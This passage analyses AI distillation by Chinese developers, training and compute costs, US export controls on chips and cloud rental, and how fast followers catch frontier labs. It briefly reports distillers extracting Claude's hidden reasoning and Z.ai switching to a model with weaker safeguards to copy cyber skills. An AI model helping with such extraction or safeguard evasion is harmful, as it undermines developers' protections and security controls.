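The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Beijing encourages the technique to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Anthropic's complaint is about fraud, stolen credentials and broken contracts. A government could punish those without restricting distillation, but other developers could still train on answers they had obtained legally.

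In a commentary first published by Lawfare, Sokhansanj argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. The best public evidence of its contribution comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own model R1 and published the results.

### What a smaller model can learn from a stronger one

Strictly speaking, distillation means training a "student" model on the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives one way of continuing a proof a probability of 60% and another 35%, a student trained on both numbers learns that the second way is reasonable too. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it produces, so developers trying to catch up use the cruder method of collecting its answers and fine-tuning their own model to predict them token by token.

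DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared for R1. The table shows how well they did.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
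| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about seven points of R1 on the AIME mathematics exam, although R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many. It fell further behind R1 on GPQA, whose science questions require more factual knowledge. The smallest student got less than half R1's score on AIME but came much closer on MATH, an easier test. The MATH scores may be inflated, however, because DeepSeek made the 7-billion-parameter student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions from memory.

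A student model may need few training examples. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and other universities made a model called s1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Gemini model. They chose the questions from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. s1 scored higher than o1-preview on AIME, and training on the whole pool produced about the same performance as training on the 1,000.

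A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics. The most likely explanation for s1's results is that Qwen had already learned the mathematics in pre-training, and the examples taught it to reason at length and check its work. If so, distillation is very good at bringing out abilities the student model nearly has but less good at supplying knowledge it lacks, which would also explain the GPQA results. A developer trying to catch up still needs a strong base model, at the usual cost.

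### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation could help a company with a tenth of a leader's compute. On MATH, models distilled from R1 matched the scores of models that had used "multiple orders of magnitude" more pre-training compute, which literally means hundreds or thousands of times more. On GPQA, the saving was only several-fold. Epoch AI found the difference between the two tests suspicious and looked for evidence from broader sets of tests.

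It found two examples. One is OLMo 3, with at most a sixfold saving in training text. The other is OpenAI's "mini" models, whose speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Even so, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Both examples have obvious weaknesses, since one measures training text and the other parameters, and neither converts directly into compute. The mini models also do noticeably worse on some tests, especially of factual recall.

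Epoch AI concludes, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. A company that cares about only a few skills could save more. Popular benchmarks may therefore understate how far a distilled model lags behind the frontier on other work.

The volumes in Anthropic's reports were large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged about 5,000 tokens each, so that

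800,000 × 5,000 = 4 billion tokens

were enough to distil R1. For MiniMax, it multiplied 10 million exchanges by 10,000 tokens, a length suggested by the researcher Nathan Lambert, and got 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much. Spread over the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic counted, 100 billion tokens come to about 7,700 per exchange. Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

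At the same 10,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced only 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distil R1. The campaign Anthropic reported in February is therefore unlikely to account for much of DeepSeek's progress, unless the exchanges were unusually valuable. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train R1's base model. These figures are very rough, since nobody outside the companies knows how long the exchanges were or how many were kept after filtering.

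### What followers still have to do themselves

Lambert gives another reason, which Epoch AI accepts, why distillation is not the full explanation. To work well in many different settings, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts. Copied answers show the student model how the teacher succeeded, but not how to recover from the student's own typical mistakes. A developer trying to catch up must therefore pay for the computing and build its own training environments, which are the simulated workplaces and automatic checks that a model practises with.

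The September report weakens this argument somewhat. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop its reinforcement-learning environments, Z.ai used it to write tasks and tests, and Xiaomi used it to reconstruct programming environments from records of its customers' sessions. A follower still has to run the reinforcement learning, but a leader's model can do part of the preparation. Any customer who uses Claude for programming gets similar help, so Anthropic would find it difficult to block this use without refusing ordinary engineering work.

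Dependence on a teacher model also has a drawback that benchmark scores don't measure. According to Reuters, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who fine-tuned a Qwen model on o1's answers in November 2024 warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.

### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weakness in hacking?

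Kimi K3 came close to the frontier on general benchmarks in July 2026 but did much worse in the cyber tests run by CAISI and UK AISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training data would contain plenty of programming and office work but little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. The institutes switched off those filters when they tested the American models, so they were comparing K3 with abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service.

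Z.ai's behaviour supports this idea. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to distil Claude Fable's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because the filters spoiled the results, and turned to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that American government testers later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cyber tasks and found that it could turn software flaws into complete working attacks. In the institutes' ExploitBench test, neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had gained full control of the target in any of the 41 cases. But Z.ai had also written its own hacking challenges from public lists of software flaws, so the improvement may be due as much to practice on those as to the copied answers.

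In Anthropic's own experiments, however, a model distilled from a frontier model became more capable in dangerous areas such as cyber and biology even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about them, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic has not published the size of this effect. If it is large, a shortage of hacking examples should have hurt K3 less than The Decoder's explanation requires.

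DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed about as far on hacking challenges as it did on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, whose questions no safety filter would block. Its weak cyber score therefore looks like part of a general weakness on hard and unfamiliar tasks, and the same may be true of K3.

Kratsios's more specific claim that Moonshot distilled Fable also has little public support. Anthropic's September report describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, and the only distillation case it links to Fable is Z.ai's.

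Blocked training data is therefore a plausible partial cause of K3's weakness, but the evidence doesn't separate it from the other explanations. An experiment could do so by fine-tuning two copies of the same base model on a leading model's outputs, one with hacking examples and one without, and comparing how much each improves on cyber tests and on equally hard tests of other skills. Anthropic may have the material to do this but has published no such comparison.

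### Hiding the reasoning

Leading developers mainly protect the chain of thought, which is the most useful part of an answer for training. OpenAI hid it from the start with o1. Google at first showed users Gemini's reasoning, then hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic gives users a summary and keeps the full text encrypted.

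These measures only partly worked. The September report describes several developers who found ways to make Claude reveal reasoning that Anthropic meant to hide. Anthropic responded by restricting what customers can do with the encrypted text. *Preserved thinking* explains that if customers who connect their own software to Anthropic's newest models change the earlier part of a conversation, Claude can no longer use its old reasoning. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. Honest developers also have to adapt, because many of them shorten long conversations to save money.

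On 12 October Anthropic announced that these and other measures had cut how much reasoning text distillers extracted by 90 to 99% (The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). The measures include a two-stage filter that detects extraction attempts and bans on tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic says the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of honest requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million. Since late September it has also charged for some blocked requests, so that repeated attempts cost money. Anthropic says it has turned away a significant amount of revenue.

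KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own platform, and that nobody has audited it. The figure also doesn't account for distillers who moved to other companies' models. The reduction may not be large enough to make distillation useless. A developer that could previously extract 100 billion tokens of reasoning would still get between 1 and 10 billion, and DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1. However, collecting a given amount would take longer, and the leader's models would have improved in the meantime.

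Restricting access to a model is a stronger defence. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected customers. Followers then have to learn from the best model they can access, and the leader keeps the advantage of its restricted model. The leader also loses sales, so restricting access makes more sense for a model that is too dangerous to sell widely than for one that has to earn back its training costs.

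A few defences make copying easier to detect or less useful without blocking it. A researcher at a Chinese company told The Information that GPT-6 and the Fable models seemed to favour certain less common words, leaving a statistical fingerprint in their answers. SBS News' *"우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*, a Korean summary of that article, adds that Chinese developers had noticed shallower answers, or answers from a weaker model, when their questions looked suspicious. These are impressions from users who could not see what the American companies had changed.

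### Have the defences slowed anyone down?

The first reports of delays came in late November. Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month and had missed the date. One of them partly blamed the safeguards against distillation. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size. Another person said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that the company had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become so difficult to use.

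For DeepSeek, the evidence is an internal forecast. SBS News cites an unnamed source who said people at the company expected its lag behind the best American models to grow to nine months, from the current three to six, if the United States blocked distillation completely. Some coverage reads as if this had already begun. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* combines the estimate with the effects of new chip restrictions and notes that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In July, the gap between the two companies' best models was only three points. Two developments unrelated to distillation then widened it. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models, and Anthropic released a much better model.

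The forecast is still a useful rough estimate from people who know DeepSeek's work. It implies that access to American models' outputs is worth three to six months. At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, that would be 3.5 to 7 points, a large share of the gap that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models in the first half of 2026. Even so, under the forecast DeepSeek would be about nine months behind, less than the 16 months Meta needed to match GPT-4.

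A complete block also seems unlikely. Chinese employees told The Information that extracting the full reasoning of the best American models was becoming almost impossible, but their companies have teams looking for other methods. In one method, an American model reviews the Chinese model's answer and suggests corrections, so the Chinese developer learns from the criticism without seeing the American model's hidden reasoning. Moonshot's move to Google and Meta suggests that followers can keep distilling as long as one strong model remains easy to query, even if it isn't the best.

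## MiniMax and Z.ai: following with a tenth of the compute

A follower that copies a leader's outputs still needs chips for its own training and experiments. Developers rarely publish what this costs, but MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose much of it when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two companies combined.

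### What the two companies spent

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares MiniMax's and Z.ai's research compute with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Research compute includes experiments and final training runs. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the first two.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute in a year | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
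| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final training runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. Its final training runs alone cost more than all the research compute of the two Chinese companies.

Computing also took up 79% of MiniMax's research budget in the first nine months of 2025, five times as much as research salaries. That ratio is towards the low end of the range Cottier gave for GPT-3-like projects.

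Both companies have since raised their budgets. MiniMax spent $296.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, up from $124.3 million a year earlier, and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes most of the increase to cloud computing for training. Z.ai spent 3.18 billion yuan (about $440 million) in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). It spent another 2.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half loss narrows* (2026). These totals include salaries, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

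### The cost of a training run

Denain and Wu took the companies' research compute from the prospectuses but had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For most models they started with the training compute in Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do per second if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the number of operations one chip completes per hour.

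GLM-4.7, a later Z.ai model than those in the study, makes a simple example. Suppose that its training took 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour:

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600 ≈ 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per GPU-hour

4.4 × 10²⁴ / 8.9 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 4.9 million GPU-hours

4.9 million × $2 ≈ $10 million

Nobody outside the companies knows the utilisation or price. Denain and Wu assume that utilisation in pre-training is probably between 15 and 35% and that an hour costs between $1.50 and $3. GLM-4.7 would then have cost about $5 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $25 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price.

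Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends most of the process writing answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu put chip utilisation during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix. If a tenth of GLM-4.7's compute went to reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the cost estimate would rise from $10 million to $14 million.

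Denain and Wu turned these ranges into an interval for each company by repeating the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. In each repetition they used the same utilisation and price for all models, because they think both depend mostly on the market and the period. Errors in these two inputs therefore shift all of a company's training runs in the same direction and don't average out.

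### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A leader has to try many ideas because it can't know which will work at a large scale. A follower can learn some of what worked from papers, rumours, the leader's model and its outputs. If that lets the follower skip many experiments, it should be able to put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs.

MiniMax fits this prediction, with more than twice OpenAI's share. According to Anthropic, it also collected the most material from Claude in the campaigns reported in February. Z.ai was a follower too, but its share is barely higher than OpenAI's.

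MiniMax's high share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could say only that its final run probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4 to 23.5%), almost the same as Z.ai's. The 12.2% figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on research for Hailuo.

Denain and Wu also seem to have misdated MiniMax's $141 million. They say it covers October 2024 to September 2025, but MiniMax reports $140.6 million for calendar year 2024 in its draft prospectus. Its figures for the period they name add up to $180 million, which would lower its share from 22.6% to about 18%.

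Z.ai's figure may have the same problem. At the exchange rate in the study, $216 million is about 1.56 billion yuan, or 71% of the research and development spending that GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025) reports for Z.ai in 2024. GF Securities, a Chinese broker, reports 1.15 billion yuan in computing fees for the first half of 2025, which is a similar share (72%) of research and development spending in that period. So the $216 million probably also belongs to 2024. If Z.ai spread its computing evenly over that year, it spent about $270 million in the period that Denain and Wu name, and its share falls to about 10%. MiniMax would still be ahead of the other two, but by less.

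Z.ai's figure covers only computing that it bought from other companies and leaves out some equipment that it owns, which also affects the comparison. At all three companies, chips probably sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so final runs account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending. Denain and Wu conclude that three data points with such wide margins of error are not strong evidence for or against the prediction.

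Even exact shares would be hard to interpret. A follower may run few experiments because it has learned from the leader or because it can't afford more. It could also use what it learned to choose better experiments without running fewer.

The absolute amounts are better evidence that followers save on exploration. Apart from final training runs, Z.ai spent about 4% as much as OpenAI, and in 2026 its GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the frontier. Z.ai is unlikely to have found everything it needed on that budget without learning from others. The 4% figure overstates the saving, though, because OpenAI's spending also covered basic research and Z.ai's budget had grown by the time it built GLM-5.2.

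### Getting more out of each chip

Developers with few chips can reduce the computing a model needs in several ways. The most common is a mixture of experts, which let DeepSeek pre-train V3-Base with about an eighteenth of the compute that a dense model of the same size would need for the same text.

Another is to calculate with shorter numbers. A chip can do more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, and Denain and Wu assume a peak speed about 50% higher. At the same utilisation, GLM-4.7 would then cost about $6.5 million instead of $10 million. But shorter numbers cause larger rounding errors, and even 16-bit numbers caused problems when Meta trained OPT-175B. MiniMax-M2 is the only model in the study whose developer reported training with 8-bit numbers.

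MiniMax has also used a form of *attention* that needs less compute. Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). It multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key to estimate how relevant that earlier token is. It then applies an exponential function to the results and uses the outputs as weights to average the values.

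Because of the exponential, the network has to repeat this for every pair of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, and one of a million tokens has about 500 billion. A text 1,000 times as long therefore takes a million times as much work.

*Linear attention* leaves out the exponential, which allows the network to do the sum in a different order:

Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = q · Σ (kᵢ vᵢ)

Here kᵢvᵢ is a table of the products of every number in the key with every number in the value. The sum on the right doesn't depend on the query, so the network can keep it as a running total and add one table for each new token. A text that is 1,000 times longer then takes only 1,000 times as much work.

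The running total stays the same size however long the text is, so the network loses some details. To compensate, developers often keep a few layers of standard attention. MiniMax combined a version of the running-total method, called lightning attention, with a mixture of experts in a model that can read up to a million tokens at once. MiniMax credits the speed of its later M2 model to the mixture-of-experts design.

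Z.ai recently claimed that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion.

### Why leaders can copy the savings

These methods help a follower catch up only if they help it more than they help the leader. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and the follower publishes a method that halves the compute needed to train a model. Once the leader adopts the method, each has twice as much effective compute, and the leader still has ten times as much as the follower.

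Leaders can easily adopt such methods because many Chinese developers publish their models and papers, and American laboratories read them. Epoch AI adds that researchers move in both directions. Methods that save the most compute in very large training runs even favour the leader.

Scarcity may make followers more inventive, because a developer with few chips has to look for savings and loses less money if a risky design fails. DeepSeek, for example, invented GRPO and a cheaper form of attention. But leaders have the large amount of compute needed to test whether a method works at scale. They also pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. It doubts that developers with less compute will innovate faster, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed most of the major innovations,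 including the modern Transformer-based language model and reasoning models.

### Where Chinese developers get their chips

China can't yet make enough advanced chips of its own. Since 2019, the US and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. Since December 2024, US rules have also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches global problems, Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026.

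80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much available. Most of the difference comes from China's use of American chips, which will provide about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. China will then have roughly three times as much as its own chips provide. Dividing 50 by three gives about 17, close to the estimate of 16, although this mixes yearly production with chips already in use.

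Some American chips reach China legally. Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the export limits. In January 2026 the US government also approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers. Smugglers bring in other chips. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth, some of them relabeled with an invented brand.

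Renting is the largest source of computing power. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data in their suitcases, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Their company had rented about 300 servers there and planned to bring the finished model home. Renting is especially important for MiniMax, which uses only cloud services for its research computing, and Z.ai, which seems to rely mainly on outside suppliers.

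A gap in the rules made this possible. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a US rule of October 2023 banned exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but left unstated whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. The US government now says that the 2023 rule banned such rentals all along.

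### The limit on renting

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department explicitly restricted renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply these chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that share work count as one, and access through an intermediary is included. Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exception for some American companies.

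The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800, so under the earlier assumptions, training GLM-4.7 on 750 H100s would have taken about nine months. The engineers who flew to Malaysia had probably rented about 2,400 chips, assuming eight per server. A company could perhaps run small experiments in several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit in each, but it could hardly train a large model that way.

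The rule took effect on 19 November, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that parties to certain existing arrangements have 90 days to get a licence. Some Chinese customers could therefore keep their rented chips until mid-February 2027. By December, most of the expected effects had not yet happened.

But suppliers and customers had already reacted. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its partners to stop delivering servers to four Southeast Asian countries. It adds that Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, so at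 least some of the shortage comes from the rules rather than a lack of chips.

Z.ai's GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, was already late when the rule took effect. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. But the rule took effect in the month when Z.ai had planned to release the model, so the safeguards against distillation, which one of Reuters' sources partly blamed, explain the timing better. The same source said the rule could still delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times.

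Moonshot may be more exposed because it prefers to rent abroad. A person with knowledge of the company told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies worldwide, so renting there would not avoid it. The company also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

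### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

DeepSeek has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia's chips, with mixed results. In August 2025 it delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). In April 2026 it adapted its V4 models to run on Huawei chips, but running a finished model is easier than training one. Two people in the chip industry said DeepSeek had still used Nvidia chips for training (The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*). Huawei says its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model.

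In September, DeepSeek and Huawei released free programming tools for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, they support 8-bit and 4-bit calculations and send each token's data to the right experts in a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek can therefore keep using its main methods for saving compute when it switches chips. However, the tools work only on the newest Huawei chips and have attracted far less interest from programmers than the Nvidia versions, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* (2026).

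iXBT's *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to pre-train its next-generation model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950. If DeepSeek succeeds, V5 will be its first major model pre-trained on Huawei chips from the start. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

Huawei's chips are still much slower than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists the Ascend 950DT, the training version, at 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers. That is about two thirds the speed Denain and Wu assume for the H800, an old Nvidia chip. With 4-bit numbers, the 950DT reaches 2 × 10¹⁵, while Nvidia's new Rubin chip is rated at 35 to 50 × 10¹⁵. Huawei can partly make up for this by connecting many chips, and it worked with DeepSeek on a system that links 128 of them. But it then has to make many more chips than Nvidia to provide the same computing power.

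Z.ai is also using more Chinese chips. The company, which reports to investors as Knowledge Atlas, says its GLM models run about as efficiently on them as on the best foreign chips. The company's claim covers running the models, not training them.

### Does the shortage slow them down?

Some people in the industry think the controls have had little effect. In July 2025 Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said the company had enough computing power for now and didn't need to buy more chips (Ta Nea's *Η Κίνα λανσάρει νέο μοντέλο Al με χαμηλότερο κόστος από το DeepSeek* (2025)). Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said in May 2026 that the controls were "not freezing" Chinese AI but forcing China to build an alternative to American technology.

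Neither statement shows that the shortage does no harm. Zhang was talking about the period of GLM-4.5, which had about half as many parameters as DeepSeek's model. GLM-5.5 is roughly nine times as large as GLM-4.5. Z.ai was also reportedly planning to sell shares, which gave Zhang a reason to sound confident. Sun's remark is compatible with slower progress, since a company that has to rewrite its software for new chips has less time to improve its models.

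Tang Jie, one of Z.ai's founders, took the opposite view, saying that the truth may be that the gap between American and Chinese AI "is actually widening". Epoch AI, which quoted him in April 2026, guessed that the capability gap had stayed fairly stable because the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute had not changed much so far. It expected American data-centre construction and the export controls to widen the compute gap in the near term. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China would be about 13 months behind if compute alone decided the lag, about twice its measured lag of six and a half months.

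Moonshot's forecast of longer intervals between releases is more specific evidence that the shortage matters, because it includes a cause and a size for the delay. But the forecast comes from one anonymous source and assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, which had not happened by December 2026.

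## What speeds and slows catch-up, and what follows for forecasts

In its forecast, Moonshot treats chips as the main limit on how fast it can catch up. The cases since 2020 only partly support this. The table's compute column compares training runs, except in the last row, which compares research budgets from about 2024.

| Leader and follower | Lag | Follower's compute relative to the leader's | What the leader had disclosed | How the follower got the rest |
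|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, Gopher | 7 months to the end of training, 19 to publication | About 1.6 times | Architecture, size, compute, main settings | Staff who were already building larger models |
| GPT-3, OPT-175B | 23 months | At least a third | The same | Experience with other large models, free software |
| GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2 | 14 months | About a twentieth (estimate) | Almost nothing | Its own efficient design |
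| GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months | About 1.8 times (estimate) | Almost nothing | Its own work on a simple design, many chips |
| o1-preview, R1 | 4.3 months | About a tenth of o1's (speculative) | The main idea and test results | Trials of several methods |
| o3, Grok 4 | 2.8 months | Unknown, probably large | Test results, four months early | Experienced founders, a huge cluster |
| GPT-5.2, GLM-5.2 | 6 months | About 1/23 | Very little | Published research, its own experiments |

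The lags in the table are much shorter in the later cases, even though leaders disclosed less over the same period. This shows that other changes outweighed whatever delay secrecy caused, but it gives little reason to think that secrecy helps followers.

Relative compute doesn't correlate with the lag. Meta used about 38 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V2, yet matched GPT-4 two months later than DeepSeek did. The kind of advance seems to matter more. Meta needed a huge pre-training run to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek matched o1-preview with a short post-training run on a base model it already had. The starting date matters too, since about 16 months of OPT-175B's 23-month lag had passed before Meta began.

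Seven cases can't isolate the effect of secrecy. As leaders disclosed less, followers also gained money, experience, better free software and stronger models to query, so many combinations of causes fit the table equally well. The table also leaves out developers who never caught up, such as EleutherAI, and secrecy may have hurt them most. A leader also has more reason to hide its methods when rivals are close behind, so the length of the lag may affect secrecy as well as be affected by it.

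A better test would compare two advances of similar difficulty from the same year, only one of which the leader had explained. Reasoning models offer the closest comparison. DeepSeek took 130 days to follow o1-preview, which OpenAI had described only vaguely, while the ByteDance team published a working recipe 56 days after DeepSeek explained R1-Zero. But the 74-day difference is not a fair measure of the delay caused by OpenAI's secrecy, because the ByteDance team used a much smaller model and trained it only on mathematics. Cottier estimates the effect more directly, suggesting that missing code and data delayed EleutherAI by about three months, though this is a guess about one small group.

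### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why followers can keep reaching old frontiers without ever taking the lead. In their model, a developer invests i dollars, which buy b operations, and those operations produce performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The function f_h improves as chips get cheaper, and f_a improves as training methods get better. Any improvement has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget, including the leader's, buys better performance.

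Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual, none of whom can at first afford a new capability. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it first, then the medium-sized one, and finally the individual. By then the large company has used the same improvements to go well beyond that capability, and the order of the three has not changed.

The order can change if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from better methods and everyone else catches up. A benchmark, such as GPQA, can have a ceiling even when the skill it tests doesn't.

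The basic model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone gets each improvement at once, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop these assumptions one at a time. The gap widens because leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret. When leaders release their weights, others can use those models without paying to train their own.

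The access effect also limits how long governments can control a capability by watching large clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would have to keep lowering the compute threshold above which they monitor training. If a single consumer chip could ever train a dangerous model, monitoring would probably become infeasible.

### A simple formula for the lag

Suppose a leader uses an amount of compute C to reach some capability, and the compute needed for it then falls r-fold a year. After t years, a developer needs only C/rᵗ. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the capability when

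C/rᵗ = C/10, which gives t = ln 10 / ln r.

If r is 3, t is 2.30/1.10, or about 2.1 years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that takes 10,000 chips to train in 2022 takes about 1,000 in 2024.

The rate of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and other researchers on pre-training between 2012 and 2023. In a later paper, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a rate of 6. They described a model's capability as

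capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To measure k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used one recipe throughout. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on k. With the value from Llama 2 alone the rate is 4, and with the value from Llama 3.1 alone it is 20. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50.

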